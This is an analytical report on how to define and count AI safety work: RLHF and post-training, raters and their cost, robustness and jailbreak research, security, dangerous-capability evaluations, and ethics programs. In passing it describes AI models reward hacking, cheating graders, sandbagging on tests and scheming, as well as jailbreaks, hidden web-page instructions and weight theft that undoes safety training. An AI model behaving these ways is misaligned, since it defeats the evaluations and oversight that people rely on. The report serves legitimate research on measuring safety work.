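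They also disagreed about John Schulman, whose team Christiano believed had built ChatGPT. Christiano thought Schulman would have built it, or something equally good, in any case. The critic thought Schulman cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was speeding up commercialization. In August 2024, Schulman left OpenAI for its competitor Anthropic "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" (Fortune, 2024). This suggests that his interest in safety was real, but we can't tell from it what he would have done in 2022. An estimator who wanted to classify ChatGPT's developers by motive would face the same problem with each of them.

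### What has happened since

Post-training, the training that follows the text-prediction stage, has become far more important. SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering chips and AI, reports that OpenAI used a single base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and GPT-5. It attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training and to more computing power for reinforcement learning. Christiano had said that RLHF was then a minor factor in companies' revenue, though he expected its importance to grow.

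Much of the newer training doesn't use human preferences, however. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describe how it works. A model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a grader, usually automated, scores the attempt, for example by running tests on the code. People in the industry tend to treat this as a separate category from RLHF, and it often involves different companies.

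Later progress doesn't settle the argument about RLHF. Critics could say that ChatGPT's success helped pay for the newer methods. Christiano's defenders could say that so many companies now do post-training that somebody would surely have started anyway. But most of those companies started after ChatGPT had shown how much money there was in it, so we can infer little from their number about how long the delay would have been.

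The two kinds of feedback also overlap. There is no automatic test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report on people who train AI. A grader can then score answers against the criteria.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in a training task. Amodei and colleagues listed reward hacking as a safety problem in 2016. Vendors now work on it for commercial reasons, since a model that cheats the grader hasn't learned the task their customer paid for. A definition of safety work based on content could include these vendors, but one based on motive would exclude nearly all of them.

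### Four kinds of work

People use "RLHF" loosely for at least four kinds of work. In the table, the narrow and broad rules consider only the content of the work, while the intent-based rule counts only people trying to prevent catastrophe.

| Work | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Intent-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on how the method fails | Yes, if the failure would matter in advanced AI | Yes | Often |
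| Training models to refuse harmful requests | Only for dangers such as biological weapons | Yes | Varies by team |
| General tuning for helpfulness | No | Mostly no | Rarely, but Christiano's early work would pass |
| Paid rating of outputs | Rarely | Only time spent on harmful outputs | Almost never |

Research on model failures is the easiest to classify. OpenAI's job posting *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes work on "confessions", in which a model learns to report shortcomings, including cheating and scheming, in an answer it has just given. Most estimators would count this as safety work, although admitting mistakes also makes a product easier to sell.

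Refusal training prevents some harm, but even people who work on safety training may give it little weight. Google DeepMind's job posting *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* groups refusal tuning with "surface-level safety methods" designed for single exchanges, and describes them as insufficient for agents that plan and act over long periods.

Tuning for helpfulness can use the same tools as safety research. In OpenAI's *Agent Post-Training, Personality* role, the hire would collect preference data and improve reward models so that agents are pleasant and useful to work with. The job also covers whether an agent "handles disagreement honestly". An estimator using a broad definition of safety work might count that part, but couldn't tell from the posting how much of the week it takes up.

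If intent determines what counts as AI safety work, it is unclear whose intent matters when the work is done by paid raters. 凤凰网 reported on a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost work to AI, needed money for rent and took a job with Mercor, a company that sells training data. Katya wrote sample requests, ideal answers and scoring criteria, but never learned which company's model they were for or what the project was meant to achieve. Even if the unnamed client wanted the data to make a model safer, the work wouldn't count as safety work based on Katya's motive, though it might based on the client's.

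### Tests for borderline work

A popular test is whether a company would do the work anyway for profit. This test suits a donor who wants to know what work companies neglect, but it is a poor measure of how much safety work exists, because profitable work can still prevent harm. For example, airlines have commercial reasons to maintain their engines, and that maintenance prevents crashes.

The answer also changes over time. In 2017 few companies would have paid for RLHF, so the early research would have passed the test. By 2023 companies had found out how useful it was, so the same research would probably have failed. Under this test the field shrinks whenever one of its methods succeeds commercially. The answer is also usually a guess. In the argument over Schulman, Christiano and the critic disagreed even though both knew a lot about the people involved.

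Another test is whether the work improves safety more than capability. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an essay on work that does both, names RLHF as the most prominent example. If researchers found a way to train a reward model on a tenth as many comparisons, a company could use it for either purpose. It could pay experts to spend ten times as long on each comparison, which would help it supervise models on problems that are hard to judge, or it could keep its old raters and improve its product more cheaply.

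The effects on safety and capabilities have no common unit, and scores on many alignment benchmarks rise with general capability anyway. People also disagree about which capabilities matter. Christiano thought RLHF made models more useful without adding much to the abilities that make them dangerous. Someone who agrees will count little as a contribution to capabilities, while the critic would include ChatGPT's whole effect on investment.

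A third test is whether the work would still matter for much stronger systems. This is the closest of the three to the narrow sense of AI safety, but it depends on a forecast. Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021, wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that the company's plan involved "perfecting RLHF", using AI to help people evaluate models, and automating alignment research. The goal was only to align a system that could make more progress on alignment than people could. Under that plan, RLHF could matter a lot even if it eventually stopped working. Someone who thinks the plan is hopeless would give most of the same work a weight near zero.

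Experiments can replace a little of this guesswork. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* raises the question of whether the effects of teaching a model about well-behaved AI survive later training in reasoning. The experiment provides evidence about today's leading models, but nobody can yet run it on the systems the test covers. If stronger models would need a different safeguard, the test would also exclude one that keeps a current model from helping a terrorist.

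Estimators can use the first test to measure neglect and the third to get a narrow count, as long as they publish their assumptions. Both tests work better on particular tasks than on RLHF as a whole.

### How companies divide the work

Company documents from the past two years suggest that using organization charts to count the alignment team and leave out the post-training team, though simpler, would include some people who don't do safety work and exclude some who do.

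OpenAI's Alignment Science posting calls for reinforcement learning experiments on honesty and on following the user's intent, and for putting successful techniques into deployed models. A separate department, Safety Systems, also trains models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes turning real failures of AI agents into training signals to prevent similar incidents. The Personality team is in a third department, Agents.

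Anthropic mixes the purposes more openly. Its *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* job listing describes training, including RLHF, that improves its products' "capabilities, alignment, and safety". It lists a keen interest in AI safety only as something strong candidates may have. The company has also had a team for training models in honesty, character and harmlessness, described in Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*. Counting only the second team would set f, the share of time spent on safety, to zero for the first, but any other value would be a guess.

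Google DeepMind has a Gemini Safety team, an AGI Safety team and a Gemini post-training organization. When the AGI Safety team compared its cost with a large funder's grants in 2025, it counted only the team motivated by AGI safety. It left out colleagues improving RLHF or robustness, although it considered their research clearly relevant.

Job openings give a rough idea of how much the choice matters. OpenAI advertised 785 jobs in September 2026. This table adds up its openings for researchers in the relevant departments, leaving out software engineers:

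| Openings counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 |
| Also Safety Systems | 12 |
| Also Post-training | 20 |
| Also jobs titled "Agent Post-Training" | 28 |

Openings are a poor guide to current staff, as Denain and Hutcheson warned, but the same choice would affect a staff count.

Reorganizations can change the result too. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI was moving its Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, into Post Training. McAleese estimated that OpenAI had 15 technical safety staff in total that month. An estimator who counted the Model Behavior team but excluded Post Training would have recorded a large loss, even if all 14 kept doing the same work. A team's name can also suggest the wrong kind of work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that this team, whose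 seven members moved to other teams in early 2026, existed to promote the company's mission.

### Raters and the money spent on them

Counting raters could change a total much more than counting any of these teams. According to 凤凰网, Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If they average ten hours each, they make up 7,500 FTEs, almost seven times McAleese's total for the whole field. If 5% of their time goes to judging harmful outputs, a broad rule would count 375 FTEs. Both the ten hours and the 5% are invented, because no public figures exist for either, but the gap between 375 and 7,500 is wide enough that estimators need to state which rater hours they count.

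Spending raises the same problem. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. At that rate, contractors received roughly $410 million in those six months. A competitor, Handshake, takes in nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, according to *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg).

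*Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article, cites rough estimates by investors and insiders that AI developers together spent over $10 billion on training data that year. Counting 5% of that as safety work would add $500 million to the estimated size of the field. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's figures imply that philanthropists gave $450 million to $750 million to AI safety and security in 2024.

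## Robustness, security and dangerous-capability testing

Robustness research tries to make AI systems keep working as intended when someone attacks them or when conditions change. For example, training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests does little good if users can easily talk it out of refusing. Much of the research concerns image-recognition software, yet many estimators count it as AI safety. Depending on how they treat it, a paper count can shrink by an eighth or grow about eightfold.

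### Adversarial examples, distribution shift and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model fail. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) shows a photo of a panda that a model confidently labels a gibbon after an attacker slightly alters the pixels. To find such an alteration, the attacker works out which tiny changes make a wrong answer more likely, then makes many of them at once. In the version that researchers have studied most, the attacker looks for the change δ that does the following:

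maximize L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel i

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, f is the model, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. With a limit of 8/255, the attacker can change each pixel by about 3% of its full range, so the picture looks much the same to a person. The usual defense is to generate many such images and train the model on them.

Distribution shift can occur without an attacker, whenever a system meets conditions that differ from its training data. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses stop signs as an example. A sign may be tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and a self-driving car should sometimes ignore one, such as when a traffic officer is holding it upside down.

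Jailbreaks are the chatbot version of adversarial examples, but they are harder to study, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Anyone can check whether a model has mistaken a panda for a gibbon, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even a harmless one. Jailbreaks also have no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. Attackers can use role-play, long conversations or strings of gibberish, and if they have a copy of the model, they can retrain it.

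### How misread images came to count as AI safety

Two papers, from 2014 and 2015, introduced adversarial examples. The first showed that changes invisible to people could make a network classify a school bus or a white dog as an ostrich (Toner and Acharya, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, 2022). Its title, "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", didn't mention safety.

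"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) included distribution shift among its five problems, but it defined its subject as accidents and treated security as a separate, closely related field. Eight months later, a 2017 OpenAI post called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety". The post said that people usually associate AI safety with controlling systems much smarter than humans. Nobody could experiment on such systems, but adversarial examples showed that even simple models already behaved in ways their designers didn't intend.

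Others adopted the classification. Hendrycks and colleagues listed robustness first among their four areas of machine learning safety, and CSET devoted a brief to adversarial examples in its *Key Concepts in AI Safety* series. But estimators could count most of the later papers whether or not the researchers who wrote them accepted OpenAI's argument or even knew about it.

### The size of the literature

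The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples. A reading guide by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, put the number of such papers at more than 1,000. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement by a Waseda University research group that has continued it. The group trained a classifier on Carlini's entries and used it to find another 2,806 papers up to September 1, 2026, for a total of 16,503.

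The August 2026 papers include studies of attacks on malware detectors, face recognition, chest X-ray software and drones, as well as jailbreaks of chatbots. The classifier accepts any paper it rates at least 40% likely to belong, so it includes some that fit poorly. One paper is about using machine learning to protect websites from a common kind of hacking, not about attacks on AI.

Robustness groups made up 40% of the papers in Toner and Acharya's count. They started from groups of papers that cite one another and kept eight groups with a lot of research on robustness, interpretability or reward learning (having a system learn what people want). These eight groups held 15,197 papers. The largest had 4,406, almost all about adversarial examples, and two smaller robustness groups brought the robustness total to 6,154.

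The search terms may have favored research on attacks over research on accidents. Toner and Acharya searched for "adversarial example" but not for "distributional shift", because researchers in many areas of machine learning use the second phrase. A safety count can therefore underrepresent a topic whose terms are also common outside safety research.

Adversarial robustness makes up a smaller share of the 2026 conference count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which puts work on the reliability of ordinary models in a separate class:

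| Count | Total papers | Without adversarial robustness | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | 15,197 | 10,791 | 29% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2,328 | 2,030 | 13% |

For Toner and Acharya, the table removes only the largest group. Some papers on adversarial examples remain in the other two robustness groups.

Adding all of Carlini's list and its continuation to the conference count of 2,328 safety papers would have a much larger effect. The total would be between 16,503, if all of those papers were already on the list, and 18,831, if none were, or seven to eight times the conference count. Part of the increase would come from a change of sampling frame, though, since the list includes preprints that no conference accepted.

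ETO already counts this research because its definition of AI safety includes adversarial inputs. If all 13,697 of Carlini's entries were in ETO's latest total of about 56,000, they would make up 24% of it. The true share could be lower, because some entries fall outside the years ETO covers, or higher, because ETO also includes journal articles that were never preprints.

### Should robustness research count?

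In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that papers on defenses against adversarial examples had mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They gave the example of someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match who wants to evade software that detects copyrighted video. Viewers are happy to watch a cropped picture, so the streamer has no reason to keep the changes invisible, and a defense against invisible changes wouldn't help much. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that there were other reasons to study invisible changes, such as learning how models generalize, but wanted researchers to state theirs.

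The argument for counting robustness research is stronger where the attacker is another AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system trained to get high scores from another model, as in RLHF, is rewarded for finding inputs that the scoring model wrongly rates highly. These inputs are a kind of adversarial example, found by the training process rather than by a hacker. Anyone who worries about reward hacking in advanced AI therefore has a reason to count research on making reward models robust. That reason doesn't apply to a paper on clothing that hides people from cameras, unless its methods also work for reward models.

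Jailbreak defenses arguably count as AI safety work too, even in the narrow sense. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its refusal is useful only if a determined user can't bypass it.

Customers also pay for reliability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists concerns about reliability and security among the main obstacles to using AI agents, and describes progress on these concerns as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". An estimate that excludes what companies would do anyway for profit would therefore omit much of the work on reliability and security.

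But commercial demand doesn't cover all reliability work equally. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that companies have incentives to make systems partly robust, but not to prepare them for rare events outside past experience. A self-driving car company will deal with tilted stop signs because its cars encounter them every day. It has less reason to spend money on a situation that nobody has seen yet. Competition can also weaken the incentive. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 737 MAX, which Boeing designed with unsafe shortcuts to keep up with its competitors. Two crashes killed 346 people, even though airlines and passengers wanted safe planes.

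After a decade of research, even the simplified problem of defending models against small changes to images remains largely unsolved, and Rando and colleagues think language models have made robustness harder to achieve. People often find better attacks than automated searches do, and researchers can't tell whether a defense would survive an attack nobody has tried. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

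If they are right, the number of papers is a very poor measure of how safe AI systems have become. It is still a reasonable measure of effort, since research on a disease counts as medical research even if it hasn't produced a cure. An estimate of contributions could include the papers with a low relevance weight.

It makes sense to include nearly all of this literature in a broad count. The best candidates for a narrow count are research on robust reward models and defenses against severe misuse. Most research on image misclassification would qualify for the narrow count only if an estimator had evidence that its methods transfer to advanced systems.

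### Safety and security

Whether defenses against attackers belong in AI safety also depends on how people separate safety from security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* illustrates the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a number computed from the text. Bob recomputes it, and if the two numbers differ, he knows something went wrong. This protects against accidents but not against an attacker, Eve, who can change the message and compute a new checksum. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a car that drives well in rain may have no protection against someone hacking its brakes.

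Security includes at least three kinds of work. The first is stopping attackers from making a model do harm, for example with a jailbreak or with instructions hidden in a web page that an AI agent reads. The second is protecting the model itself, including its weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. The third is using AI to protect other software.

Existing rules treat these jobs very differently:

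| Job | *AI Safety vs. AI Security* | ETO's definition of safety | Hendrycks and colleagues' agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with unfamiliar conditions | Safety | Included | Included |
| Resisting attacks on a model's behavior | Security | Included | Included |
| Keeping thieves from taking the weights | Security | Probably excluded | Included |
| Using AI to find flaws in other software | Neither | Excluded | Included |

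The last row follows from the Emerging Technology Observatory's definition, which excludes research on using AI to solve existing safety problems in other fields. Detecting intruders on a computer network is one of its examples. Staff counts also have gaps. McAleese's rule for AI companies, for example, counts a full-time team of jailbreak researchers but not the security department.

The main argument for including security staff is that other safeguards depend on their work. Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, which undoes its safety training. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) argues that people managing AI risks need both safety and security perspectives, and that poor and inconsistent definitions obscure this need. Governments also mix the two. For example, Japan's AI Safety Institute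 publishes *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a guide that calls AI-specific security measures essential.

A security department does a lot of work unrelated to AI harm, such as protecting payroll records and office laptops. It also guards model weights partly for their commercial value. Counting the whole department would therefore overstate the amount of safety work, and excluding it would omit the work that is relevant.

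Security and safety can also conflict. Training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and publishing details of how it works can help attackers as well as the people fixing it. These conflicts don't justify leaving security work out of the count, but time spent on it doesn't always improve safety.

### Searching for software flaws

The bottom row of the table used to matter little, but AI companies now run large searches for flaws in other people's software. The Singapore Consensus reports that new AI models have increased the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Its research priorities include AI tools that favor defenders and faster ways to fix flaws in critical infrastructure.

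These searches should be included if the aim is to count work that reduces harm from AI. When a model can find a flaw easily, attackers with a similar model may find it too, so fixing it first reduces a danger that AI has increased. But the flaw already existed, and someone could have exploited it without AI. The model's ability to find flaws is also useful to attackers, and a successful search advertises the company's model. If every fix counts as AI safety because an attacker might use AI, much of ordinary cybersecurity would count too.

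Anyone counting this work must also decide whether it ends when a flaw is reported or when it is fixed. If a search reports 400 flaws to the software's maintainers and they have fixed 30 a few months later, the count could be either 400 or 30. Some of the remaining flaws may be fixed later, but until then the reports alone don't protect anyone from an attack.

The same question affects staff counts. Suppose 50 people at an AI company work full-time on a search, and 1,000 maintainers elsewhere each spend a twentieth of their time fixing what it finds. The search and the repairs each take 50 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Counting only the company's staff would leave out the people who remove the danger, although it would be simpler. The clearest solution is to report this work separately, so that readers who consider it cybersecurity can subtract it.

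### How dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a model on tasks such as breaking into a test network or planning a laboratory procedure. Evaluators try to get the best performance they can from the model, which they call elicitation. They may try many prompts, give the model software tools or retrain it, because otherwise they would underestimate what a determined criminal could do with it. For models whose weights will be public, the Singapore Consensus recommends retraining them to cause harm before release to find the worst case.

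The result is a score, and evaluators need something to compare it with. An uplift study measures how much a model adds to what people can already do:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose a study finds that 30% of novices complete a task with the model's help and 20% with only a search engine. The uplift is 10 percentage points. That figure doesn't show whether the model is too dangerous to release, so the Singapore Consensus calls for pairing such studies with thresholds for unacceptable risk.

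A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. The evaluators may have missed a better prompt, or the model may have recognized the test and performed badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

AI companies test their own models, and several outside groups do similar work. METR mainly studies how much AI agents can do without human help. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model deceives people or pursues hidden goals. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test models for dangers including cyberattacks and weapons. Some of this work measures what a model can do, and some measures what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to deceive its users but rarely do so.

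### Does measuring danger count as safety work?

Evaluation can make AI safer if the results change what people do. The Singapore Consensus puts risk assessment first among its areas of safety research because such assessments inform decisions about development and deployment. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people can make a model safer when they know what it can do.

Suppose a company tests a new model, finds that it deceives people more often than the previous one did, and cancels the release for that reason. The test has contributed to safety, even though it didn't change the model.

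Such a case would be weaker support for dangerous-capability evaluation in particular, because the failure concerned the model's behavior, not its ability to do something like design a weapon. Who runs the test also matters, because a company can act on its own results, while an outside evaluator can publish a worrying result but may have no power to stop a release.

Critics can answer that measuring a danger doesn't reduce it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that once researchers identify a hazardous capability, someone still has to prevent or remove it. One can roughly express a test's value as p × h, where p is the chance that the result changes a decision and h is the harm that the change would prevent. If a company would release the model whatever the result, and nobody else acts on the result, p is zero and the test prevents no harm. But estimators usually can't know p in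 advance, and few apply such a strict standard to other research, such as interpretability, which also doesn't make a model safer until someone uses its findings.

A second objection is that evaluation can help developers build the capabilities it measures. Much of the newer training that Barber and Denain describe consists of a task and an automated grader. A test of hacking ability can have the same parts, so a developer could train a model on it and make the model better at hacking. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping their tasks private, and large companies already have many tasks of their own. The objection is more serious for elicitation methods, because a technique that improves a model's performance in a test will probably do so in a product too.

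Tests can also cause harm directly. Suppose evaluators tell a model to attack a simulated network, but a configuration error has connected the test environment to the internet. The model could then break into a real company's systems while following its instructions.

One reply is that better isolation would prevent most accidents of this kind, and the Singapore Consensus lists secure infrastructure for evaluations as a priority. An accident might also reveal something the test wasn't designed to measure, such as whether the model stops when it sees signs that its surroundings are real. That would be useful, but it wouldn't offset the harm to the systems' owners. An estimator who uses relevance weights could give hazardous tests a lower weight, but it would be odd to exclude all evaluation because some evaluators make mistakes.

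On balance, evaluation belongs in most counts of safety work, preferably as a separate subtotal. How much it adds to the total depends heavily on whether the count measures staff or papers. METR and the UK institute account for 81 of McAleese's 604 technical FTEs, or 13%, although some of their staff may do other research. Papers on dangerous-capability evaluations make up only 55 of the 2,328 safety papers in the 2026 conference count, or 2%.

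## Fairness, ethics and responsible AI programs

AI ethics researchers mostly study harms from systems already in use, such as lending software that treats one racial group worse than another. Companies address many of the same problems through responsible AI programs. Including the ethics research roughly doubles a count of safety papers. Including the company programs has a less certain effect on a headcount, because each company decides who belongs to its program.

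Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, gives examples of the main kinds of work:

- **Measuring bias:** a bank compares its credit-scoring model's approval and error rates across demographic groups.
- **Auditing:** a city keeps logs of how it trained and used a model so that auditors can replay important decisions.
- **Documenting data:** a logistics firm records where all its training data came from.
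- **Assigning accountability:** an online platform names the person responsible for its recommendation system and specifies who can approve changes.

Measuring bias requires choosing what to measure. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A bank that could predict repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people. Its error rate would be zero for both groups, but its approval rates would be 60% and 40%. To approve 50 people from each group, it would have to reject 10 people in the first group who would repay and approve 10 in the second who wouldn't. Researchers can calculate the effects of either policy, but choosing between them is a value judgment.

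*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces the fairness research community to data mining researchers who began to worry about biased systems in the mid-2000s. Interest grew after the news organization ProPublica reported racial inequalities in software used in pretrial detention decisions, and after legal scholars argued that such systems could violate anti-discrimination law. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency grew into a separate conference, now called FAccT. As of 2021, AI safety had no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at larger ones.

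This history affects paper counts. Roytburg and Miller drew 1,349 of their 6,442 papers from two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, and only 112 from a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

### Roytburg and Miller's count

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and found about 11,800 that matched at least one of their 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove those that weren't mainly about safety or ethics.

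The second filter, a language model, was added because the keywords let in too many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model could remove false positives but couldn't recover papers that the keywords had missed, so the final collection probably leaves out more ethics research than safety research. The true losses may be larger than in the test, because the test's safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords.

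Roytburg and Miller labeled a paper purely safety if all its keyword matches came from the safety list, purely ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They labeled each author by combining the scores of that author's papers.

| Label | Papers | Authors | Authors with at least two papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely safety | 2,874 | 9,634 | 1,233 |
| Purely ethics | 2,959 | 7,264 | 1,003 |
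| Mixed | 609 | 3,792 | 2,328 |
| Total | 6,442 | 20,690 | 4,564 |

The purely safety and mixed papers total 3,483, and adding the purely ethics papers raises this by 85%, to 6,442. Starting from the purely safety papers alone, the total rises to 2.2 times its original size. Under Silva and Oduro's narrower rule for safety, adding ethics nearly triples the count.

Safety and ethics overlap more in their authors than in their papers. There are 13,426 authors with any safety work and 11,056 with any ethics work. Adding these gives 24,482, which is too high because 3,792 authors have both kinds of work and are counted twice.

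### How separate the two groups are

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group. They calculated this only for authors with at least two papers, 51% of whom were mixed. If two groups of equal size collaborated at random, the figure would be about 50%, so 83.1% suggests a strong preference for collaborating within one's own group.

Part of this preference comes from the method, which labels authors by the keywords in their papers. Two people who wrote all their papers together automatically get the same label. A purely safety author can't have written a paper with a purely ethics author, because its keywords would count toward both authors' labels. Every collaboration across groups must therefore involve a mixed author. The percentage depends on whether the calculation assigns mixed authors to the side they lean toward or treats them as a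 third group, which the paper doesn't specify. Its statistical tests compare the result with randomly shuffled labels, which makes coincidence unlikely but doesn't remove the effect of shared papers.

The split also depends on the choice of keywords. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper about explaining loan decisions could count as mixed if it used both words, or as purely safety if it used only the first. The safety list also includes common words such as "testing" and "validation", and a single match can make a fairness paper count as mixed. The language model assigned papers to safety or ethics when it filtered them, but the published split uses the keywords.

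Another of Roytburg and Miller's measures makes the divide look smaller. They checked what share of author pairs they could connect through a chain of at most five collaborations. The share was 23.6% for safety pairs, 15.0% for ethics pairs, and 16.9% for pairs with one author from each side. Ethics authors were therefore slightly more likely to be connected in this way to safety authors than to one another.

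The two groups could both be doing safety work even though they are probably distinct communities. Engineers who study bridges rarely write papers with engineers who study aircraft, but both can be working on safety.

### Should the two counts be joined?

Some ethics researchers object to combining counts of ethics and safety work because they think concern about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the Distraction Argument. A combined total would hide the shift they worry about, because it would stay the same if 1,000 people moved from research on bias to research on extinction.

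It is less clear how much diversion happens. Roytburg and Miller describe the two communities as having separate funding streams and academic departments. A donor who cares only about extinction won't necessarily give fairness research the money they withhold from safety research. The argument is stronger for things both groups compete for, such as policymakers' attention.

The Scoping Argument, on the other side, holds that ethics researchers often make recommendations that engineers can't easily put into practice. An engineer can't tell from a call for "justice", for example, what to change in a model. This is a fair complaint about some of the literature but not about work on bias measurement, which can specify exactly which error rates to compare. It is also a better reason to give some work a low relevance weight than to exclude the whole field, since much theoretical safety research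 is hard to put into practice too.

People who want to count ethics and safety work together can point to problems the two fields share. Ethics researchers who work on transparency and safety researchers who work on interpretability both want to know why a system behaves as it does. Accountability and scalable oversight both require people to supervise systems reliably. Roytburg and Miller suggest that interpretability methods could help auditors find bias, and that ethics researchers' methods for involving the public could help determine which human values an AI system should follow.

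Even when two goals share problems, progress on one doesn't necessarily help with the other. Stanford HAI reports that gains in privacy can reduce fairness and that gains in safety can reduce accuracy. A combined total can therefore include projects that partly work against each other.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety covers most fairness research, but a count limited to work on preventing catastrophe can leave most of it out. A table with separate rows for safety, ethics and mixed work would support both counts.

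### The AI Index's wider category

Stanford HAI treats safety as one of 14 dimensions of responsible AI, along with privacy, factual accuracy and environmental sustainability. It defines responsible AI as practices and governance mechanisms meant to ensure that AI systems are "safe, fair, and beneficial" and perform as intended.

Using keywords, the Index found 1,521 responsible AI papers at six conferences in 2025, up 19% from 1,278 in 2024.

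| Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 521 | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | 408 | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 355 | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 186 | 248 |

The rows for 2025 add up to 1,756 because some papers belong to more than one subject. Counting all responsible AI as safety would give 1,521 papers instead of 641, or 2.4 times as many.

Silva and Oduro counted 1,282 safety papers for the same year, twice the Index's figure for security and safety, even though they defined safety narrowly. They covered ten conferences, while the Index covered six. They also counted much of interpretability as safety, while the Index has a separate category for transparency and explainability.

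The number of responsible AI papers has more than quadrupled since 2019, when the Index found 329. But their share of all papers at the four general conferences has stayed around 8%, so most of the growth seems to come from the conferences getting larger. A chart of the totals alone would probably overstate how much researchers' interest in the subject has grown.

### Who belongs to a company program

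Microsoft has published unusually specific headcounts. Its *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) reported nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. For the others, it was a core part of a job in an area such as engineering, research, policy or sales. According to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), this "community" grew 16.6% in the second half of 2023, from 350 to over 400.

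Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) adds that more than half of the 400-person team worked on responsible AI full-time. The new members included existing employees as well as new hires, so some of the growth came from giving current staff new duties.

The number of FTEs depends on how much time part-time members contribute. The table assumes 408 people in the second count, exactly half of them full-time.

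| Time that part-time members spend on responsible AI | First count | Second count | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 151 FTEs | 224 FTEs | 49% |
| 50% | 240 FTEs | 306 FTEs | 28% |

In either case, FTEs grew faster than the headcount, because a larger share of the group worked full-time.

*Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), a critique by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, used a rough figure of 300 FTEs. That would be at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce, which an outside company had put at 7,133 people in 2023. The critique also argued that much of the work was ordinary product research, such as a prototype Excel tool that helps users assess AI-written code.

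The critique is right that the headcount is a poor guide to work on extreme risks, but some of its evidence is weak. Microsoft presented the Excel tool as part of an effort to keep people from relying too heavily on AI output, which could count as safety work in the broad sense. The critique also faulted the team for spending time on speeding up scientific discovery. In Microsoft's report, that was one goal of a program that gives outside academics access to AI models, so it isn't evidence of what the 400 people do. The critique noted that words like "catastrophe" and "weapon" never appear in the report, but Microsoft promises there to have outside testing for capabilities related to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

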